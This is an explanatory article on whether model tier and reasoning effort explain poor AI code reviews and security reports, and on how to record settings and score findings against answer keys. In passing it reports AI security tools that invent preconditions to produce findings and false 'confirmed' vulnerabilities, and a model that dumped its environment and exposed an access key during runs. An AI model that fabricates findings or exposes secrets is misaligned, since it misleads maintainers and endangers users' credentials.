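# Do model tier and reasoning effort determine the quality of AI code review and security analysis, and how can that be tested?

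## The claim that a poor AI review came from a cheap model or a low setting

AI code review uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find and report defects in source code. AI security analysis uses the same kind of program to look specifically for defects that an attacker could exploit. The companies that make the models sell them in several sizes at different prices, and many let the customer set how much work a model does on each request. When a review turns out badly, people often say that somebody used a cheap model or left the setting too low.

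Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In a case from May 2026, he received a security report on curl that someone else had produced for him with Mythos. Anthropic was then withholding that model from general release because it judged the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's security team spent some hours on the list and kept one item, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already sets out.

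The usual reply to a result like this is that a better model at a higher setting would not have made the mistake. Nobody in Stenberg's account says this, and Anthropic had no obviously stronger model to offer. The setting could have been too low, since the account gives no effort level. The reply fits an earlier curl report much better. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024) describes a submission from the autumn of 2023 which falsely alleged that details of an unpublished vulnerability had leaked onto the internet. The text combined pieces of older issues, and the submitter volunteered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had helped to find the problem. Such reports are no longer typical at curl, and in 2026 Stenberg wrote, "The slop is gone". Better models are a likely reason, although the tools around the models and the people using them also changed in those years.

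### Three claims in one reply

The reply runs together three claims:

1. This run used a weak configuration, meaning a small model, a low effort setting or both.
2. A stronger configuration would have done better on this code.
3. Model tier and effort determine the quality of AI reviews in general.

A log, an invoice or a settings page settles whether a run used a weak configuration if it shows the exact model version and effort level used for that run.

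Such a record does not show that a stronger configuration would have avoided the error, because strong configurations also make errors, as in the Mythos report. Testing that requires reviewing the same code again with one thing changed, repeating both versions several times because results vary, and scoring every review against a list of the code's actual defects.

Testing the general claim requires many such experiments, on different codebases, models and kinds of defect. If tier and effort *determined* quality, two attempts by the same model at the same effort level on the same code would always be equally good, and the instructions and files supplied would make no difference. A weaker claim worth testing is that tier and effort account for most of the difference in quality between good and bad reviews.

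Even if more expensive models and higher effort settings generally produce better reviews, a particular poor review could have another cause. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found that models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. They note that a user receives one run, never the average. (Several of the team work at Together AI, which sells access to models.)

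### Models, tokens, tiers and harnesses

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, gives the example of the keyword `const`, which might become the number 1978. The model uses the sequence of numbers so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the computation, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes.

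A model turns its input into probabilities using its weights, billions of numbers that the maker fixes during training and that do not change in use. The weights contain general knowledge about a programming language or a type of vulnerability, but not the code under review, which has to be included in the request. When a model reports a function that does not exist, the error comes from the weights producing a sequence that resembles the text in the training data, not from a failed lookup.

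A model's *tier* is its place in its maker's range, from small and cheap to large and expensive. In late 2026 Anthropic's range runs from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, while OpenAI recommends its Astra model for most work and offers Terra and Luna at lower cost. Changing tier means swapping one set of weights for another. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists about 117 billion weights for the larger of its two open models and about 21 billion for the smaller. Tier is distinct from age, and a product can run an old model without making that obvious. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode in April 2026 still ran on a much older and weaker model than its users would expect.

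The *harness*, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies code, tools and instructions and determines when a run ends. Claude Code, the Anthropic programming tool that Hallie works on, is one example. Each request it sends to the model contains the user's message, standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any files already open. The model can respond with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool, such as Read, and the file to apply it to. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the next request. Without such tools, the model has only the text it received at the start.

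A *configuration* is the combination of model version, effort, harness, prompt, tools and code supplied. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) similarly treats what the customer buys as a dated contract that includes the effort setting, or its omission, and that cannot be identified by the model's name alone. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task by one configuration. Because token choice involves chance, a second run of the same configuration can report different defects.

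### Code review, security analysis and how to score them

Programmers on a shared project usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add and remove (the "diff"). In code review, a reviewer checks whether the change works, whether it breaks something else, and often whether it is well written, before it joins the main code. In security analysis, an analyst usually examines a whole codebase, much of it years old, for ways an attacker could misuse it.

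curl has both. AI products from GitHub and Augment comment on its pull requests. Separately, three AI security tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had searched the existing code before Mythos did, and Stenberg credits them with two to three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of their findings became CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

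Code review and security analysis also differ in what makes a *finding* (one reported defect or vulnerability) correct. A crash that only the owner of a computer can cause on that computer is a bug, but hardly a vulnerability. To call something a vulnerability, the analyst needs a threat model, an account of who the attacker is and what the attacker controls. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the pseudonymous developer defnull argues that AI tools often ignore the threat model and invent preconditions to produce a finding. In defnull's experience, this happens most when someone explicitly asks for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones.

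Scoring a review requires an *answer key*, the set of defects known to be in the test code. A person or a second language model (an *LLM judge*) decides which findings match the key. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are real, and *recall* is the share of defects in the key that the review found.

Suppose the key holds 10 defects. A low-effort run reports 8 findings, of which 6 are real and match different defects, so its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A high-effort run reports 20 findings, of which 8 are real and match different defects, so its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. The high-effort run missed 2 defects instead of 4, but the reader had to spend time on 12 false findings instead of 2.

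Whether the higher setting did better, and how much the setting explains, depends on the type of failure, so a claim that a stronger configuration would have helped has to specify which failure it would have prevented. A convenient measure is the *share of failures removed*, which is the failure rate at the lower setting minus the rate at the higher one, divided by the rate at the lower one. For missed defects this is (40% − 20%) / 40%, so the higher setting removed half of the failures. For false alarms it is (25% − 60%) / 25%, or −140%, because the higher setting more than doubled the failure rate.

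The Mythos report shows how much the scoring rule matters with real findings. Its precision on "confirmed vulnerabilities" was one in five, or two in five if the ordinary bug also counts. It also described about twenty other bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives among them. Its recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of curl's vulnerabilities, and Stenberg received new reports of suspected ones while drafting his post.

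### What an effort setting changes

*Reasoning effort* is a setting, such as low, medium, high, xhigh or max, that changes how much work a model does before it answers. It doesn't change the model's weights. According to Hallie, the request includes the effort level alongside the prompt, and Anthropic has trained its models to behave differently at each level.

Reasoning effort controls, among other things, how much hidden reasoning a model does. Many current models generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer, from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, according to OpenAI's developer guide. Customers pay for these tokens as output but cannot read them. According to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the setting affects all the tokens in a response, including explanations and tool calls. At lower levels, Claude models tend to make fewer tool calls and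 to combine several operations into one. Hallie lists the number of files read and the amount of checking among the things that effort controls.

For a review, the tool calls may matter more than the reasoning. Suppose a function copies text into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. If the model reads only this function, it may well report a vulnerability. If it also opens the files that call the function, it might find that every caller checks the length first. That would rule out a false alarm, which more reasoning about the function alone could not do. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5, its small model, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it runs at low effort with a long agent prompt.

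Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A model at low effort still reasons about a sufficiently hard problem, but less than it would at a higher level. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on the total number of tokens and cuts off the output when the total reaches it. OpenAI warns that a response can hit such a limit before any visible text appears. A review cut off this way may look like the result of low effort, but raising the effort without raising the limit would make the problem worse.

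A report's length is a poor clue to the effort setting used. Anthropic notes that effort barely changes reply length on Fable 5.2, so a brief investigation can end in a long and confident report.

The *default effort* applies when the user does not choose a level. It differs between models and products and changes over time; on Anthropic's programming interface, it is high for Opus 5 and medium for Opus 5.5. The person who starts a review may have chosen neither the model nor the effort, since a company's administrator can preset both for new chats, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. OpenAI's guide gives some reason to suspect the default. It describes medium as the default for most workloads but lists "security and code review" among the common uses of xhigh, two levels up. It also advises customers to use xhigh only where their own tests show a clear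 benefit.

Some products use "effort" to mean something else. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, has two "effort levels", Lite and Balanced. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026), Balanced provides deeper analysis "from a higher-reasoning model". A customer who moves from Lite to Balanced therefore changes the model along with the effort, so comparing the two levels cannot separate the effect of the model from that of effort.

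### How makers train the levels

Sun and colleagues collected what several makers have disclosed about how their effort levels come about. The methods have little in common.

| Model | Maker | How the effort control works |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Training to follow keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a request |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | A token budget for reasoning, which the software enforces by interrupting the model |
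| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Specialist models with different length penalties and context windows, whose behaviour the maker then trains into one model |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | A penalty in training for exceeding a token budget set for each problem, with tool-call arguments included |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | A continuous effort value in training, together with a cost for every token |

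In gpt-oss, the reasoning effort control is a line of plain text such as "Reasoning: low". Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* explains that Inkling also receives its level in a system message. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes another variant for DeepSeek's newer model, an exponential token penalty.

The penalties work through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and the maker's software strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In a simplified form, the score for one attempt is

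*R = s − c · n*

where *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens generated, and *c* is the cost of a token at the effort level in force. Take *c* = 0.00001 for low effort. Another 20,000 tokens then cost 0.2 points, which pays off only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. With a cost ten times smaller for high effort, the same tokens need to add only 2 points. Over many attempts the model learns to stop early under one setting and to carry on under the other.

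A level name such as "high" has no fixed meaning across models, because each maker chooses its own costs, budgets and number of levels in this procedure. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, "high" was the lowest level at which GLM-5.2 reasoned at all, while GPT-5.6 had low and medium levels below it. The meaning can also change between versions of the same model. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5.5's levels are calibrated differently from Sonnet 5's, and that the same level does not produce the same amount of thinking. A report that a review ran at "high" is therefore incomplete without the model's name and version.

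The training also explains why a higher effort level doesn't guarantee a better result on a particular review. Sun and colleagues observe that the disclosed methods mostly reward or punish length, and that nothing in them ensures a better result from the higher setting on every task. The model has learned how much work to do at each level, but the additional work may not go to the file that matters.

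### Where people disagree

Some hold that the model or setting explains most failures. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a broad version of this view in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he divided the public into people who judge AI by outdated models and people who use the latest ones professionally, inside capable harnesses, and said that the two groups talk past each other. The view is plausible because larger models have more knowledge in their weights and higher effort leads to more checking. Its best-known advocates also tend to profit when users follow it, since Anthropic and OpenAI charge by the token and charge more per token for higher tiers. Karpathy's contrast also changes model and harness together, so even if he is right about the two groups, it does not show how much of the difference comes from the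 model.

Others put more weight on the harness and the code supplied. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tried giving a language model a diff and a "half-baked prompt". The model returned a flood of vague suggestions and invented syntax errors, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare's engineers responded by building a system to coordinate the reviews around an open-source coding agent. OpenAI similarly reports that GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the diff, found numerous high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. Hallie, writing for a company that sells larger models, still tells users to examine the prompt, the tools and the context before changing the model or the effort level. Her rule of thumb after that is to raise the effort if the model skipped a file or a test, and to choose a larger model if it had everything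 it needed, clearly did the work and was still wrong.

These two views are hard to separate because the factors interact. If a model receives only a diff and cannot open files, it can spend additional effort only on the same few lines. If it has access to the whole repository, it can use that effort to read the callers, tests and documentation. Two experimenters who raised the effort might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it matters, depending on what the model could read.

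A more cautious position is that no one can attribute a given poor report to either cause without rerunning the review. Sun and colleagues call effort a credence good, an economic term for services such as car repair whose buyers cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of the service they needed. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a good review that the high setting was necessary, and the same reasoning applies to blaming a low setting for a bad one. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* similarly notes that Stenberg had seen only a generated report on curl and never used Mythos himself, which limits any verdict on the model.

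The three false positives in that report could fit any of the explanations, and Stenberg's description of the outcome doesn't settle which is right. According to the report's note on method, the main session checked every candidate finding against the source code before recording it, which is some evidence against the idea that the run did too little checking. The error was to treat documented behaviour as a vulnerability. Perhaps the run never opened the documentation, in which case a higher effort level or a plain instruction to read it might have been enough. Perhaps the model had the documentation in its context and misjudged what curl promises its users, which would suggest that the weights were the cause. Or the request to find vulnerabilities in unusually well-tested code may have led to the mistake, as defnull's experience suggests. Distinguishing between these explanations would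 require more runs on the same version of curl, changing one factor at a time.

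## Finding out which model and settings produced a review

Rerunning a review with one thing changed requires knowing the original run's exact model version, requested and applied effort, harness version, system prompt, tools, supplied code, output token limit and date. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) similarly requires researchers to report the exact model or tool version, every parameter they set and the date of the study. It also recommends reporting default values, because these can change. Published research often doesn't meet this standard. The guidelines cite a check of 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Of the 18 that used OpenAI models and supplied their materials, only five were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

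### Where to look

In Claude Code, the evidence sits in several places, and some of it exists only if somebody asked for it before the run.

| Item | Where Claude Code keeps it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Transcript, request log | The user notes only a short name such as `opus` |
| Effort requested | Launch command, settings files, environment variable | The user changes the setting later |
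| Effort applied | Request log | Nobody switched the log on |
| Harness version | Request log, as an option | The option is off by default, and the program updates often |
| System prompt, tool descriptions, token limit | Full copies of requests | Copying is off by default |
| Code supplied | Transcript, together with the repository's history | The transcript expires, or the user never committed the changes |
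| Date | Request log | Somebody pastes the report elsewhere without it |

The first step is to copy the transcript, which Claude Code saves in plain text on the user's computer. It includes the contents of files the model opened and the output of commands it ran. According to Anthropic, Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can stop it from saving them, so the transcript of a two-month-old review may not exist.

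The next step is to look for a request log. If someone turned on telemetry before the run, Claude Code exports an entry for each request with the model, the effort level applied, the token counts and a request ID. By default, the entries omit the prompt text and the full requests. Without a log, the tester has to infer the effort level from whatever settings survive.

A commit hash (the version control identifier for one exact state of a project) is usually enough to recover the code the model could have read, but only the transcript shows what it did read. Baltes and colleagues also suggest using version control to track the files that a commercial tool automatically adds to the request.

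Other products show less, and sometimes only briefly. GitHub says that users can hover over a response in Copilot Chat to see which model wrote it, and that Copilot's command-line program prints the model's name in the terminal. In the Claude apps, users can change the model and effort at any point in a conversation, and the change applies from the next response. A screenshot of the menu taken after a review may therefore show different settings from those used for the review.

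### When the run differs from the request

A model name in a settings file may not identify a specific model. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the alias `opus` refers to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API but to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that also offers Claude models. Anthropic also switches the aliases to newer models over time.

The effort level used can also differ from the one requested. Claude Code uses the first level it finds, checking in order an environment variable, any choice made during the session, the launch command, the saved settings and the model's default. If the model doesn't support that level, Claude Code uses the next one down, so xhigh runs as high on Opus 4.6. An organisation can also cap the level. In an interactive session, the warning that a cap has lowered the level given at launch goes to the debug log, where few users will see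 it. Helper agents that the main model starts can have their own model and effort level.

A security analysis may also come from a different model than the one the user selected. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its newer models, and they most often flag cybersecurity and biology content. When they flag a cybersecurity request to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, Claude Code normally sends it to the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. The effort level usually carries over, so a session that started on Opus 5.5 at medium continues on Opus 4.8 at medium, although Opus 4.8 defaults to high. Security material in a repository's instruction files can trigger the switch on the first request. Claude Code displays a notice in the main conversation, but a customer who receives only the finished vulnerability report won't see it, and may not know that an older,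 lower-tier model did the analysis instead of the top-tier model they chose.

Evaluation software can also convert one effort level into another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, makes a model-testing program called Inspect, which accepts seven effort values for every model and translates them into whatever the provider supports. According to *Reasoning*, a page of Inspect's documentation, high, xhigh and max all become "high" on Google's Gemini 3 and later models. On Mistral's reasoning models, everything from minimal to max becomes "high". A tester who used Inspect to compare low with max on one of these Mistral models would be running the same configuration twice, and any difference in the results would be due to chance.

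Even a correct record of the effort setting sent may not show how the provider applied it. DeepSeek currently runs low-effort requests to its V4 Pro model at high effort on its own servers. GPT-5.6 treats the effort level as a ceiling and may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt it rates as easy. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, converts effort into a token budget for models that need one. It multiplies the output limit by a ratio, 0.8 for high effort, and keeps the result between 1,024 and 128,000 tokens. High effort therefore gives a budget of 8,000 tokens when the output limit is 10,000 and 48,000 when it is 60,000, a sixfold difference that a record without the output limit would miss.

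### Defaults differ and change

Many users leave the effort at its default. Inspect's documentation lists these levels:

| Default effort | Models |
|---|---|
| max | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| high | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6 |
| medium | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon |
| low | Grok 4.3 |
| none (reasoning off) | Mistral Medium 3.5 |

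A comparison "at default settings" therefore compares models at different effort levels. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested 12 models on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, each at its provider's default. Kimi K3 completed 57 of 63 runs (90%), and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84%. If the defaults in the table applied, Kimi K3 ran at its highest effort level and GPT-5.6 Sol ran three levels below its highest. The ranking is a fair guide to what a customer gets with the default settings, but it can't show which model is better at comparable effort.

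The same model can have different default effort levels in different products. Anthropic gives high as the default for Sonnet 5.5 on its API, while Claude Code runs that model at medium. For Opus 4.7, Claude Code defaults to xhigh. Anthropic's documentation lists the API default for that model as high, but Inspect's table lists it as "adaptive", meaning that the model picks its own level. At least one of these API descriptions must be wrong or out of date, so a logged value is better evidence than documentation.

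Defaults can also change without users changing their settings. In late May 2026, Anthropic made Opus 4.8 at high effort the Claude Code default on its Max subscription (Anthropic, 2026). Later releases replaced it with Opus 5, also at high, and then with Opus 5.5 at medium. A Max subscriber who kept the default settings and updated the software would have used three models and two effort levels in about half a year. The last change lowered the effort level, but Anthropic reports that on its coding evaluations the newer model does at least as well at medium as Opus 5 did at high.

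### Products that choose for the user

Some review products set the effort automatically. Qodo, which sells AI code review, has a default mode that quickly assesses each change and then assigns it a Fast, Balanced or Deep review. In Qodo's examples, a spelling correction in the documentation gets a Fast review and a small change to billing logic gets a Deep one. A repository's owner can cap the level. Two pull requests in the same repository can therefore get different levels of review even if nobody changed a setting.

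GitHub's Copilot code review uses an undisclosed mix of models, and customers cannot switch them. According to GitHub, the product chooses between its Lite and Balanced levels by checking six possible sources in order. A choice made when requesting the review comes first, and a level used earlier on the same pull request comes second, so a colleague's earlier choice can determine the level of a new review. The built-in default comes last. It is now Balanced, but it was the lower level in June 2026 (GitHub, *Shape Copilot code review around your team*, 2026).

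Copilot's overview comment on a pull request gives the effort level of each review run, but not the model versions. The labels began with the higher level, then called Medium, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review analysis depth and efficiency updates* (2026), published in late June. A preview review from early June may have no label. If GitHub Actions, the service that runs Copilot's tools, is unavailable or fails, Copilot still posts a review, but without gathering context from the rest of the project. A poor review produced this way could easily be mistaken for the work of a weak model.

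### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code users complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude had become worse. Anthropic investigated and in April published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three separate changes.

One was a lower default effort level. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. The company restored high as the default on 7 April.

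Another was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning, which it normally keeps in the conversation so that the model can see why it made a particular edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

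The last change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

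The dates make it possible to say which of the three could have affected a given run. For somebody who used Opus 4.6 with default settings and installed each release on the day it appeared, the periods were:

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort; lost reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour |
| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour |
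| 10 to 15 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limits |

Low effort could explain a bad review on 20 March, but not one on 17 April unless the user had chosen a low level, because the default was by then back at high or above. The bug is unlikely to have caused a poor automated review, because these reviews usually run from start to finish without an hour's pause.

Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's use nor its evaluations initially reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding and confirming its cause took more than a week. The users were right that something had changed. Evaluations that find no difference are weak evidence that a setting is harmless, at least if they don't resemble the users' work.

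But the users could not identify the cause from outside Anthropic. After one of them sent the company a detailed analysis, Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that a setting introduced in February hid the model's reasoning from the display without reducing it. Missing reasoning in a transcript is therefore poor evidence of low effort.

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the harness caused all three problems and that the models were not to blame. This is correct in that the weights did not change and customers who used the API directly were unaffected. But one of the problems was an effort level that the harness sent to the model, which someone studying effort would count as an effect of effort. Recording effort separately from the harness version avoids this disagreement.

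The share of the decline caused by the lower effort is unknown. Anthropic published a figure only for the length limits, based on one evaluation. For the lower effort, it reported only "slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, although the complaints were strong enough that it reversed the decision.

### The back-test

The change that introduced the bug had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic later ran its Code Review product on the pull requests responsible. When given the additional repositories needed for complete context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

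This is a real defect in production code with a known answer, and it shows that an AI review could have caught a mistake that people had missed. It is also some evidence that a better model would have helped. Anthropic responded by letting Code Review read additional repositories, which suggests that the company considered the missing code at least part of the problem.

The case can't show much about tier, because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are successive versions in the same tier. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because Anthropic doesn't give the effort levels. If each model ran at its Claude Code default, Opus 4.7 ran at xhigh and Opus 4.6 at high, the level below. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs either. If both models had a 50% chance of finding this bug on any attempt, a single run of each would still produce Anthropic's result one time in four. Anthropic also doesn't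 mention false alarms, and the investigators already knew which pull requests to test and which repositories mattered, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't know. Anthropic sells both models and the review product, although it published the result as part of an admission of its own mistakes.

### A record to attach to a review

A short record, written on the day of the run, avoids most of these problems. The entries here are invented:

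| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and runs | 2 December 2026; one run, no others discarded |
| Model | `claude-opus-5-5` on every request; no switch to another model |
| Effort | Requested xhigh; log shows xhigh on every request |
| Harness | Claude Code 2.1.318 |
| Prompt | Review prompt and project instructions attached; full system prompt not saved |
| Tools | File reading, text search and shell commands; no web access |
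| Code | Whole repository at commit `4e1f09c`, plus the diff under review |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens per request; no request reached it |
| Unknown | Any changes on the provider's servers |

The "unknown" row matters because readers could otherwise mistake a blank for a default setting. Baltes and colleagues likewise ask researchers who use commercial tools to report the available information and acknowledge what is missing. The record should include the provider's fingerprint, a code that identifies the state of its system, if one is supplied. A fingerprint can show that the system has changed since the run, but it can't restore the old system.

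A transcript is an even better record, if someone checks it for secrets before sharing it. Kryukov and Petrov published full transcripts of all 792 runs, including every command and verdict. They first had to remove an access key, because one of the models had listed the contents of its environment at the start of many runs.

If nobody recorded the model or settings, the date and product name may still narrow the possibilities. A Claude Code review from 20 March 2026 probably ran at medium effort, because that was the default and most users kept it. But this user may have changed it, and the text of the review can't show whether they did. Rerunning the prompt today would test the current model, harness and defaults. It could show whether effort matters for this code now, but not whether a low setting made the original review worse.

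## Building an answer key and scoring the findings

If a tester reruns a poor review at a higher effort level and the second report lists different defects, comparing the two reports isn't enough to tell which is better. The second may be longer and more detailed but contain more false findings, and a reader who expects the higher setting to help will tend to judge it leniently. The tester therefore needs an answer key before the rerun, because one written afterwards is likely to favour whichever report its entries came from.

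The answer key for Anthropic's back-test on the Claude Code bug had only one entry. That was enough to check whether a review found the bug, but not to measure precision or recall.

### Where the known defects come from

The quickest way to build an answer key is to inject bugs into code. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) wrote 13 operators that each introduce one kind of mistake, such as removing a check for a missing value, and applied them to eight code templates. The software generates the key entry along with the bug, so nobody has to label anything. According to its *AI code review benchmarks*, Qodo instead added 580 issues to 100 real merged pull requests and had people validate the issues. However, injected bugs tend to be small and familiar, and the best model's score in Kumar and colleagues' test was 92% lower on real bug fixes. The surrounding code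 may also contain bugs that the key omits.

Past bug fixes provide examples of real programming mistakes. The tester traces a fix back to the change that introduced the bug and asks for a review of that change. Greptile, which sells AI code review, built a test this way from 50 fixes with one known bug each. As Qodo points out, Greptile's catch rate ignores unrelated false alarms, so a tool can raise many of them without lowering its score. Fixes are also an imprecise guide to where a bug was. Kumar and colleagues treated the lines that each fix removed or changed as the bug's location, although some of those edits were only formatting or refactoring.

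Since the fixes are public, a model may have seen them in training or may look them up through its harness. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of instruction files for coding agents, describes turning off web tools and trimming the version history as precautions. Neither removes what a model learned in training, which is a reason to prefer bugs fixed after the model's release.

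Experts can label defects that nobody has fixed yet, including design problems, but they are expensive and they disagree. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects judged proposed changes, including 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those merged changes. Approving a change is a broader decision than labelling a defect, but an answer key based on one expert's opinion probably contains a lot of noise.

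For security work, a tester can use pairs of vulnerable and patched code. A model that calls everything vulnerable scores 50%, because it gets every patched version wrong. However, the patched version may still contain other vulnerabilities. The test is also easier than a real search because somebody has already picked out the relevant function.

A reproducible crash is the best confirmation of a memory error. The reviewer supplies an input, and the tester runs it on a version of the program built with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't. This can confirm a defect that is missing from the answer key. A failed attempt proves much less, because the reviewer may have found a real bug but supplied the wrong input. Many vulnerabilities, such as a missing permission check, never cause a crash. A crash may also be irrelevant to security if it happens only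 when a test program calls a function in a way the real application never does.

*A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 104 papers and listed the limited use of checks that run the code among the field's main gaps. The c-CRAB benchmark, presented in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), tries to fill this gap by turning human review comments into tests. A coding agent revises the code according to the AI review, and the tests check whether the revision fixed the problem the human raised. But only 234 of the original 1,313 comments passed selection, and 192 of the resulting tests inspect the source text instead of running the code.

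### Defects missing from the key

Nobody knows all the defects in a real codebase, so recall can only be measured against an answer key of known issues. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, show how incomplete that key can be. They took 391 issues from human reviews of 200 pull requests, then had six models review the same changes. After 80 software engineers checked the models' comments, the key contained 1,505 issues. A review that found exactly the original 391 would have 100% recall on the old key but 26% on the new one. A review that found only genuine issues from the 1,114 added later would have zero precision on the old key.

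The four review tools passed only 20% to 32% of the tests in c-CRAB, but two annotators who inspected 92 of the tools' comments judged 77 useful. Most of the comments were about issues the human reviewers hadn't raised.

An incomplete key also distorts the share of failures removed. In the earlier example with a key of 10 defects, the higher setting halved the misses, from 4 to 2. If the code contains another 10 defects that neither run found, the misses fell from 14 to 12, a reduction of only 14%. A key that leaves out the hardest defects makes effort or tier look more important than it is.

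The remedy is to check unmatched findings from every configuration, add the genuine ones to the key and rescore all the runs. Checking only the high-effort run's extra findings would favour that run. AACR-Bench has a milder version of this problem, because all five models its makers tested had helped write the key. A new model that finds different defects may score lower than it should.

### When a finding counts as a match

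Once the key exists, someone has to decide which findings match it. A strict procedure applies four tests in order:

1. The finding names the same file as the key.
2. Its line numbers overlap with those in the key. Kumar and colleagues allow a difference of up to five lines.
3. It describes the same kind of defect.
4. It describes the same mechanism, meaning what goes wrong and why.

Software can apply the first three tests. Kumar and colleagues settled about 70% of cases this way and passed the ambiguous ones to an LLM judge. The fourth requires reading the explanation.

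A case from Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, shows why the explanation matters. A C function contained a call to `strncpy`, which copies text, that read past the end of the memory holding the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` for writing without a bounds check and praised the faulty `strncpy` call as "good practice". With invented line numbers, the scoring looks like this:

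| Test | Answer key | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | `conn.c` | `conn.c` | Match |
| Lines | 40 | 44 | Match, within five lines |
| Kind | Memory error | Memory error | Match |
| Mechanism | `strncpy` reads too far | `sprintf` writes too far | No match |

If scoring stops after the third test, this finding counts as a real defect found. With the fourth test included, it counts as a false finding and a missed defect. The stricter result is better here because a developer who trusted the report would probably rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the vulnerability in place. If the answer key had separate categories for out-of-bounds reads and writes, the finding would already have failed the third test.

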